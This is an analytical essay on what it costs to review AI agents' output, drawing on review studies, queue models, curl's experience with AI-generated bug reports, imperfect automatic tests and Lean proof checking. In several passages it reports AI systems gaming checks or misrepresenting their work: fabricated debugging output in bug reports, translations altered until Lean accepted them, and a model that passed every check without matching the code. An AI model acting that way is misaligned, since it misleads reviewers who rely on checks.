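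An increase in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to raising the threshold for reporting a target by 0.95 standard deviations, if sensitivity stays the same. If the effect carries over and causes the same shift, a reviewer who used to catch 80% of errors and reject 5% of good outputs would catch 46% and reject 0.5%.

Whether that is a mistake depends on how rare the errors are. Suppose each good output from an agent is worth $200 and each error costs $2,000. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, the lenient reviewer saves the firm about $200 per 100 outputs, because the extra good outputs accepted are worth more than the extra errors missed cost. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the same leniency costs the firm about $6,000 per 100 outputs. So a reviewer who relaxes as an agent improves may be acting sensibly, and the danger is in relaxing too early or on outputs where an error would cost far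 more than $2,000.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter review sessions should help. It is harder to change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and working in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

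### Trust in automated work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. Unlike the prevalence effect, it depends on who or what did the work. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), citing earlier research, describes developers who skip critical review of AI-generated code and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary. *3100 Opinions* reports that half of agents' requests receive no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones, which also suggests that agents' work gets less scrutiny.

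But developers often treat AI code with more suspicion than a colleague's. They accept fewer pull requests from agents and put AI code through more rounds of review. In METR's first trial, three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote. The GitHub records don't prove that reviewers are more suspicious of AI code, since agents and people submit different changes. A better test would show reviewers identical code, randomly labelled as written by a person or an AI, and count the errors they caught. From this evidence, I think some reviewers trust agents too much and others too little, and an average can hide that difference.

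*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking the AI to clarify, check or revise its answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more scientific expertise, where a mistake would be harder to spot.

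The share of answers that scientists checked could be higher or lower than a third. Someone who runs the code or looks up the original paper leaves no trace in the conversation, and a request to shorten a paragraph may count as a follow-up without any checking. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study, adds that software classified the messages and that the participants were already interested in using AI. In a survey of 251 of them, about 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited the AI's value.

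### A range for the running example

Fagan's 82% is a reasonable upper limit for ordinary review, because it came from several people inspecting both the design and the code. The lower limit comes from a hypothetical reviewer who catches half the errors in the changes they read but approves a third of changes unread, roughly the share that the average project in *3100 Opinions* merges without human review. That reviewer would catch 33% of errors. Rounding these limits gives a range of 30% to 80%, which covers nearly all the estimates in the table above. The midpoint, 55%, is a guess, since no study has measured it directly.

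The cost of a review depends on the length of the change and the number of readers. At Fagan's and Aetna's speeds, reviewing 100 lines costs from $50 for one quick reader to $880 for a slow team. The table below applies these figures to 100 outputs from two of the agents in the running example, assuming that reviewers reject no good outputs.

| Check | Cost per output | Detection rate | Agent with two large wins | Agent that is right 90% of the time |
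| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | 0% | −$12,400 | −$2,000 |
| One quick reader | $50 | 30% | +$18,600 | −$1,000 |
| One careful reader | $150 | 55% | +$38,600 | −$6,000 |
| Team, at Aetna's pace | $200 | 80% | +$63,600 | −$6,000 |
| Team, at the pace for systems software | $880 | 80% | −$4,400 | −$74,000 |

The $68,600 the firm made with a $150 check is therefore optimistic, because it assumes the check catches 80% of errors. At 55%, the firm makes $30,000 less. It should still use the first agent, because a $150 check pays for itself if it catches more than about 23% of errors. The second agent loses money in every row. With a $150 check, it would make money only if the check caught more than 85% of errors. With a $50 check, the threshold falls to 35%, so the firm would gain more from making this agent's checks cheaper than from making them stricter.

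The rate of false rejections is even less certain. Reviewers rejected 27% of the good changes in Peralta and colleagues' data if every merged change was good and so was every rejected change without a clear failure. The real figure is probably lower, because a correct change that duplicates an existing one is worth nothing. If reviewers rejected 27% of both large wins and ordinary successes, the first agent's $38,600 would fall to about $9,500.

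A firm can narrow the range for its own reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 55% of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would be between roughly 40% and 70%. At $150 each, the 50 checks would cost $7,500. The planted errors have to resemble those the agent makes, and someone has to remove any that the reviewers miss before the code is used.

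## What happens when agents produce more than people can check?

The firm in the running example pays $150 for a check, but that is the full cost only while its reviewers have time to spare. Once they are fully booked, checking one output means leaving another unchecked, and the firm loses what checking that other output would have earned. With a check that catches 55% of errors, the firm makes an average of $386 on each output from its first agent, after paying the reviewer. Using that slot for anything else costs $536, which is the reviewer's $150 plus the $386 the firm gives up.

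Suppose the reviewers can check 100 outputs a month, and the first agent produces enough to fill their time. If they check only its outputs, the firm makes $38,600. If half the checks go instead to the agent that is right 90% of the time, whose outputs lose an average of $60 each at this detection rate, the firm makes only $16,300. The number of good outputs rises from 40 to 65, so counting them would make the change look like an improvement.

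### Waiting for a reviewer

Checks become more expensive even before reviewers are fully booked, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Suppose a team reviews changes one at a time and can handle μ of them a day, while λ a day arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, where review times also vary randomly, a change spends an average of

1 / (μ − λ)

days between arriving and leaving. If the team can handle 10 changes a day, this is half a day at 8 arrivals and two days at 9.5, so 19% more arrivals make the wait four times as long. At 10 or more arrivals, the backlog grows without limit. Slower reviews have a similar effect. If each review takes 12% longer, the team can handle only about 8.9 changes a day, and the wait at 8 arrivals slightly more than doubles.

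Most of this delay falls on other people's changes. The queue holds λ/(μ − λ) changes on average, and differentiating this shows that one more change adds μ/(μ − λ)² days of waiting in total, or 40 days at 9.5 arrivals a day. The new change itself waits two of those days, and the other 38 are spread across the other changes in the queue.

If each day of delay costs the firm $20 (an invented figure), the full cost of a $150 check is as follows.

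| Arrivals a day | Average wait | Total delay from one more change | Full cost of a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 days | 0.4 days | $158 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 2.5 days | $200 |
| 9 | 1 day | 10 days | $350 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 40 days | $950 |

An output from the first agent is worth $536 before the firm pays to check it, so the firm should accept no more than about 9.3 a day. If an agent opened 30 pull requests at once, the waits would be longer than the formula predicts. Reviewers who hurry when the queue is long would shorten the waits but would probably miss more errors.

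### The limit on the total speedup

Writing code is only one part of delivering software. If it takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, and nothing else changes, delivery becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If writing takes 30% of the time, doubling its speed makes delivery 1.18 times as fast, and making it instant gives only 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, similarly puts the overall gain from doubling coding speed at 15–25%.

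The gain is smaller if review slows down. Suppose review takes 20% of delivery time and becomes 56% slower. Instant writing then makes delivery 1.23x as fast instead of 1.43x, and doubling the writing speed makes it only 1.04x as fast. If reviews take two and a half times as long, even instant writing saves no time.

The formula describes how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. A team working on many pieces at once can still deliver more of them by moving people from writing to reviewing, as long as those people understand the code.

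### What teams' records show

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, compare firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, making use of the different times at which firms adopted them. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version of their paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work and calls the two economists its collaborators. Their study is the most independent of the large ones, though firms that pay for such software may be better organised than most.

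After adoption, pull requests rose by 35.7%, but resolved issues (tasks marked as finished) rose by only 13.7%, an increase of borderline statistical significance. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

A team working at 80% of capacity couldn't handle 35.7% more changes without adding reviewers, because changes would arrive faster than it could review them. Under the simple queue model, capacity must have grown by about 21% for the wait to rise by only 56%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. If the estimates of capacity and review labour are both right, each review took about 18% more labour, which fits with the extra comments.

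Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that overloaded teams mostly approve changes without reading them properly, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He points out that the paper has no data on outages. He also thinks adding reviewers will be hard, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) reports worse results. Faros sells engineering analytics, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems that need measuring. It tracked 22,000 developers for about two years and compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

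| Measure | Chen and Stratton | Faros (vendor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests | +35.7% | +16.2% merged per developer |
| Average time in review | +56.1% until approval | +199.6% |
| Finished work | +13.7% resolved issues | +33.7% tasks per developer |
| Bugs per developer | No significant change | +54% |

Faros had no comparison group, so its figures include the effects of anything else that changed over those two years. It also left out measures that showed no significant correlation with AI use, which may make the effects of AI look larger and more consistent than they are. Its results also differ between reports. According to Dubach, Faros reported in 2025 that merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, but Faros warns that the two reports cover different sets of companies.

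The review times are at least plausible. In the simple queue, a team that starts at 80% of capacity and gets 16.2% more changes with no extra reviewers takes 184% longer, close to the 199.6% increase Faros found. The match may be a coincidence, since the average change also became 51% larger.

Faros also found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review by either people or AI. Faros' *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* attributes this to overloaded reviewers. But if this figure and the 16.2% rise in merges were measured on the same basis, the share of merges that went unreviewed rose by only about 13%, for example from 20% to 22.6%.

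DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software workers every year. According to TechTarget's *Google DORA*, teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly in 2024 but not in 2025. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI use to faster delivery and also to less reliable releases. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) calls the second link a correlation, which is a safer reading because teams that adopt AI eagerly may also take more risks in other ways. The survey also relies on people judging their own work, which the developers in METR's first trial did badly. Google, like Faros, sells products in this market.

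*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports more recent data from CircleCI, which sells a service that tests code automatically. The data cover 22 million runs of the service in August 2026. Since the first quarter, activity on unfinished changes had risen by 40%, while activity on the main versions of projects had risen by 17%. Tests were passing more often than at the start of the year, so the newer code seems to have been better, but most teams still weren't delivering faster.

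In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year simulations deserve little trust, but the gap gives managers a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff worries that they will do so by setting targets for approval time, which reviewers can meet by reading less.

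### The curl project

Open-source projects have less control over their queues than firms do, because anyone can send them work. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations. But its security team has seven members, some of whom may have only three hours a week for curl.

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for finding security vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) lists rewards of $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), Stenberg counted 477 reports up to October 2024. Of these, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 ordinary bugs, and 311 neither.

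Then worthless AI-written reports began to arrive in large numbers. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Brockmeier describes a report of a supposed new attack on curl in which the debugging tool output was fake and the function named as the cause did not exist.

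Three or four team members each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. When 15% of reports were still valid, the team spent 10 to 78 hours checking reports for each vulnerability it found. At 5%, it spent 30 to 240 hours, which would cost $4,500 to $36,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers. The average reward was about $1,150, so most of the cost of the bounty was the team's time.

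Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, on 2 January 2026 that curl received 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024. In one week of December 2025, twelve reports came in through HackerOne, the website that handled the bounty, and the team confirmed none of them. But a week earlier, curl had three vulnerabilities awaiting publication, all found with AI tools. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg had also used such tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. A rule that ignored everything involving AI would have excluded these findings as well as the worthless reports.

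curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments over the life of the programme. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, found this to be a mistake and moved back on 1 March, without the money.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports were again real vulnerabilities, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have discouraged some careless senders, but Stenberg had seen little difference in the first few days. Better AI models probably explain more of the change, since the total number of reports rose after the bounty ended.

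Once the reports improved, curl was getting as many vulnerabilities per report as before the slop, but its team was far more overloaded. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) reported an average of more than one a day and said he spent almost all his time on them. If each report took as long to check as in 2025, the 86 reports of 2024 would have taken 2.5 to 20 hours a week, and seven reports a week would take 10 to 84 hours. Valid reports probably take longer than false ones, because somebody has to write a fix, work out when the error entered the code and publish an explanation.

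In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the results after the team assessed all of them.

| Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty, up to October 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| First half of 2025 | about 5% | not given | not given |
| 2026, before the scan | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
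| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

Only one of the 45 findings was completely wrong, but users had never run into most of the real problems. Stenberg considers the five vulnerabilities minor and says that curl may reconsider its participation if later scans are similar. The team had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat lowers the share of findings that qualified (11%).

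Anyone who checked only those 45 findings would have missed the scanner's most valuable result. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic had used it to find a flaw that, in rare conditions, could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. curl rated the flaw high severity, the first such rating since 2023. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would release its next version early to fix it. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as in the whole history of the bounty.

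When Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, people from Firefox, Git, Python, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects said they saw the same trend. At his talk in February, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% rise in reports.

### Why people send too much

If a report costs s to prepare, has a probability p of being valid and earns a reward r if it is, the sender expects to gain by sending it when pr > s. But the project must also spend c on checking the report, which the sender has no reason to consider. If a valid report is worth V to the project, sending it is worthwhile overall only if pV > s + c.

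This mattered less when reports took work to prepare. If finding and describing a flaw costs $100 of the sender's time, a report is worth preparing for a $500 reward only if it has at least a 20% chance of being right. If an AI model reduces the cost to $1, a 0.2% chance is enough. At that rate, the project would check 500 reports for each valid one, at a cost of at least $112,500 by the estimate above.

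Money isn't the only reason people send bad reports. Stenberg thinks many senders believed they were helping, which means they overestimated p, and removing the reward doesn't correct that mistake. Someone who wants credit for finding a vulnerability also has an r above zero even when nobody pays.

Firms face the same problem when developers open pull requests that their colleagues have to check. A survey by Atlassian, a vendor of tools for software teams, found that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Unlike curl, which has no authority over strangers, a firm can at least require its developers to review their agents' work before passing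 it on.

### Which remedies lose the fewest good submissions?

The bluntest remedy is to limit the total number of submissions. If a project receives seven reports a week and accepts the first three, it loses 57% of the good ones along with 57% of the rest. A limit per sender encourages people to choose their best reports, but it penalizes those who find the most. The security company Aisle found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year. With a limit of one report a month, roughly 23 of them would have had to wait or go unreported.

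If senders must pay a deposit D that is refunded only when the report is valid, sending is worthwhile only when p > (s + D)/(r + D). With a $500 reward, a $1 cost and a $50 deposit, the sender needs at least a 9% chance of being right, instead of 0.2%. The deposit should deter few people who know what they have found, but it also excludes anyone who can't or won't pay. Without a reward, a deposit could drive away most good senders, because even a valid report would earn them nothing. Stenberg considered the idea but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money.

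Lowering the reputation scores of people who send bad reports loses almost no good reports, but it also stops very few bad ones. Stenberg observed that a sender with a bad score can open a new account the next week. Accepting reports only from established accounts would stop far more bad reports, but would also lose every good report from a newcomer. According to Brockmeier, a form that asked senders whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

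Requiring senders to include a working demonstration of the flaw is more promising. Stenberg notes that building one used to be difficult and now takes a prompt or two, so the requirement would add little work for honest senders. It would mainly exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger on demand. The project has to run the demonstration itself, since the fake attack in 2025 also came with what looked like proof. Somebody also still has to judge whether the flaw matters, because a demonstration shows only that something goes wrong. Anthropic's 45 findings came with demonstrations, and at most four of them could have failed such a test. The other 41 were real problems, but 36 of those weren't vulnerabilities.

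Refusing all security reports from outsiders saves the most reviewing time, but it also loses the most valid reports. curl tried this for July 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The maintainers rested and reviewed pull requests that had been waiting while security reports took up their time. At one report a day, with 15–16% of them valid, the closure would have delayed or lost about five vulnerabilities. Stenberg had expected a flood of reports when curl reopened in August, but only seven came in the first week, and the team had confirmed one of them when he wrote. The project published ten vulnerabilities on 2 September, so the pause doesn't seem to have stopped people reporting for long. A permanent closure would have done much more harm, because the serious flaw in September was reported by an outsider.

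| Remedy | Effect on good submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Accepting three of seven reports a week | Loses 57% |
| One report per sender a month | Delays or loses about 23 of Aisle's 35 |
| $50 deposit with a $500 reward | Loses those from people who can't or won't pay |
| Lower scores for bad reports | Loses almost none, but stops few bad ones |
| Established accounts only | Loses all from newcomers |
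| Working demonstration | Loses flaws that are hard to reproduce |
| Closing for a month | Delays or loses about five |
| Closing permanently | Loses all from outsiders |

Since 26 October, curl has tried to spread the work among more people rather than reduce the number of reports. It now asks senders to post minor flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This need not lose any good reports, but it gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, so serious flaws stay private. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl also tells senders to explain the problem briefly in their own words rather than paste in long AI-generated explanations. If ten minutes of the sender's work saves four reviewers five minutes each, it saves ten minutes overall, and the person who chose to send the report does the extra work.

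## Can machines do the checking?

Automatic checks are cheap enough for a firm to run on every output, and they don't hold up work. Software teams already run automatic tests on most changes, and some also ask an AI model to review them. Both are imperfect verifiers, meaning they sometimes pass bad outputs or reject good ones. People make these mistakes too, but an agent can submit work to an automatic check thousands of times, so even rare mistakes by the check have many chances to occur.

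Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are good, and a test passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it passes 95 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones. Only 95 of the 275 that pass, or about 35%, are good. Although the test classifies most outputs of either kind correctly, most of those that pass are bad because bad outputs outnumber good ones nine to one.

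If a good output is worth $200 and an error costs $2,000, a firm that used every output that passed the test would lose an average of about $1,240 on each one. The test is still worth running as a first filter. If a human check costs $150 and is always right, checking every output costs the firm $1,500 for each good one it finds, and checking only the 275 that pass the test lowers that to about $430.

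### Running the agent until something passes

A firm could also skip the human check, run the agent repeatedly and use the first output that passes. Let a be the chance that an attempt is good and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. After up to N attempts, the chance of ending up with a good output is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The first factor is the share of passing outputs that are good, which stays at 35% however many times the agent runs. The second is the chance that at least one output passes, which approaches 1 as the number of runs, N, grows.

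| Attempts allowed | Firm uses a good output | Firm uses a bad output | At least one attempt would be good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.5% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 28% | 52% | 41% |
| 10 | 33% | 63% | 65% |
| 20 | 34% | 65% | 88% |

To raise the limit, the firm needs a test that passes fewer bad outputs. If the test passed 5% of them instead of 20%, the limit would rise to 68%. Passing every good output would raise it only to 36%.

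Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They ran AI models many times on each problem, checked the programs with the problem's original tests, and then used much larger sets of hidden tests to find which passing programs were correct. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first tries.

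The number of attempts didn't affect whether using the agent saved time when the reviewer was perfect, but it matters a lot when the test is imperfect. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the test, and treated computing as free. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared when the penalty was 4, and zero when the penalty was high enough.

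Later attempts are worse because the agent solves the easy problems first. Suppose 50 tasks are easy and 50 are hard. On an easy task, each attempt has an 80% chance of being right and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing the check. On a hard task, every attempt is wrong, but 5% pass the check anyway.

| Attempt | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Worthwhile if an error costs less than |
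| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40 | 3.5 | 11.4 good outputs |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 good outputs |
| Third | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.6 good outputs |

By the third attempt, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so most of the outputs that pass are wrong. If an error costs as much as four good outputs are worth, the firm should allow one attempt and then give the task to a person.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks. On one set of programming problems that the earlier study also used, only 1.5% of wrong programs from an old, weak model passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. This seems to conflict with the earlier result because Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass, while the earlier study reports the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, about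 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 5% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each one is much more likely to pass.

A firm should therefore measure its tests again when it changes agents. If a test gives a score rather than only a pass or fail, the firm can also raise the pass mark. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker model on 19 automatic scorers, and the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of them. After he reset the pass marks so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true of only nine, about what chance would produce.

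### What maintainers thought of code that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge code that passes automatic tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests to check whether an AI model has solved each one. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

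The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years before. METR didn't tell them who had written which change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68% figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The models' adjusted merge rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

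The adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, a merge rate of 34% would mean only about 41% of the changes were good. The baseline is also uncertain. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score for the same 34% merge rate between 43% and 63%.

Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or had poor-quality code that, for example, ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 did worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

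A firm might accept ugly code that works, but it can't ignore the other two reasons. The tests rarely failed valid changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

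The study has several limits. Human developers can normally respond to a reviewer's comments, but the models had one attempt and could not. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, though METR told them that the changes had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. Newer models may do better, and the evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores is weak.

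METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change from scratch, but its write-up gives neither figure. METR's *Research Update* (2025) offers a rough substitute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 larger tasks, which had taken people 1.3 hours on average, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR's staff examined 15 of the resulting pull requests and judged none ready to merge. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes each to fix, and that the average across all 15 would be 42 minutes.

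At those rates, starting from a draft that passes the tests is faster than working by hand if instructing the agent and reviewing the draft take less than 52 minutes in total. For an average draft, the limit is 36 minutes. But METR's staff made their estimates by comparing each draft with the finished human version, which somebody doing the work for the first time wouldn't have.

### Choosing the highest score

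Some automatic checks produce a score, so a firm can generate many outputs and use the one that scores highest. Suppose the outputs are worth $2,000 on average with a standard deviation of $500, and each score equals the true value plus a random error with the same standard deviation. If the values and errors are normally distributed, the highest of 100 scores averages about $3,770, but the output with that score is worth only about $2,890 on average.

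Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse. Each score is right on average, but the highest one usually belongs to an output whose error was positive. To correct for it, the firm can move each score towards the average:

estimated value = average + r × (score − average),

where r is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. Here r is one half. If every score is equally precise, the correction doesn't change which output comes first, but it can change whether using that output is worthwhile. If some scores are noisier, it can also change the order. A score of $4,000 with r = 0.2 gives an estimate of $2,400, while a score of $3,000 with r = 0.8 gives $2,800.

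In this example, choosing from more outputs still helps, because the best score reflects both a high value and a lucky error. It stops helping if the errors have heavier tails than the values. Suppose the scores are exact except for one output in 1,000, whose score is too high by a random amount between $100,000 and $10 million. An output with such an error always ranks first, but its true value is no better than average.

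| Outputs scored | Chance that no score is badly wrong | Average gain over a random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | $760 |
| 100 | 90% | $1,130 |
| 1,000 | 37% | $600 |
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | About $0 |

If true values have a thin tail and independent scoring errors have a heavy one, the expected true value of the top-scoring output falls back to the average as the number of outputs grows. Generating and scoring all those outputs then gains nothing over picking one at random.

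An agent's large wins may have a heavy tail too, and then it matters which tail is heavier. Suppose both values and errors follow Pareto distributions. For very high scores, the odds that a score reflects real value are proportional to

scoreᵉ⁻ᵛ,

where v is the tail index of the values and e that of the errors. If v is 1.5 and e is 1.15, the odds fall by more than half with each tenfold rise in the score. With the two indices swapped, they more than double. High scores are therefore most useful when the scorer's mistakes are never very large, as with the random noise in Bing's tests.

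A person can recover much of the gain by checking outputs in order, starting with the highest-scored. With 1,000 outputs in the example above, it takes about two checks on average to reach the first output whose score is genuine. Those checks cost $150 each, or about $300 in total, and they raise the net gain from about $600 to about $1,300.

Iyengar found that choosing answers by score worked well on one set of questions and badly on another. On competition mathematics, the answer with the highest combined score from many AI scorers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when AI judges could only accept or reject answers. On hard science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single yes-or-no judgement. These results don't prove that the scoring errors had heavy tails, but they are a good reason for a firm to test a scorer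 on outputs of known quality before relying on it.

### What a checked proof guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean's comes much closer to certainty than tests or scores. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI models are well suited to writing proofs for these checkers because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker, a small program that people have carefully verified, rejects any invalid proof, and the agent tries again.

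When a machine can do the checking, the limit on repeated attempts disappears. An agent that finds a valid proof once in 100 attempts has a 99% chance of finding one within 459 attempts, and nobody has to read the failures. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself. One person would need about 43 working years to read the proof's 13 million lines at 150 lines an hour, the pace Fagan recommended for inspection meetings.

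People still have to check that the agent proved the right statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set reaches its maximum somewhere in the set. In Lean, the correct version states that there is one point where the function is at least as large as at every other point. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" gives the statement that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because each point can serve as its own answer. Lean accepts both statements as well-formed.

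Another version in the same paper leaves out the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes the statement false. This version is less dangerous than the trivial one, because no agent can prove it and the failure may lead someone to find the missing condition. The trivial version is easy to prove, and a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the proof would think the agent had proved the real theorem.

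*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes 13 kinds of mismatch between a textbook and its translation into Lean. Reviewers try to prove each statement or find a counterexample. A counterexample can reveal a false statement but not a trivial one, so they also compare the Lean version with the original text. In the project's proof tests, an automatic check rejects submissions that leave gaps or add new assumptions, since either could make a proof seem complete when it isn't.

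A translation can also hide an error in the original. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) retells an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models translate reasoning into Lean. The original step wrongly claimed that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI model's translation restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

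In *LeanSide* (2026), experts compared steps in students' proofs with an AI system's Lean translations. The translation changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). One common cause was that Lean couldn't process a student's mistake, so the system revised the translation until Lean accepted it, correcting the mistake in the process. If all 22 of those mistranslations hid the error from the proof checker, the detection rate would be 81%, about the same as in Aetna's inspections, even though the checker itself made no mistakes.

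Mismatches between Lean code and its intended meaning can be more common when the material is harder. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as properly written, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. The Lean code for about 38 of OpenAI's October theorems did not state the paper's main result.

Software adds another possible mismatch, because a proof may be about a simplified model of a program and not the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, describe a test in which Claude had to model a specific program. It wrote essentially a textbook description of the general method, which passed every check but had little to do with the code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the code. A proof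 about an inaccurate model of a program can still help people find bugs, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the program they run.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs about real software used to be expensive. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying it took 20 person-years. At $150 an hour, that is about $6 million, or $690 a line.

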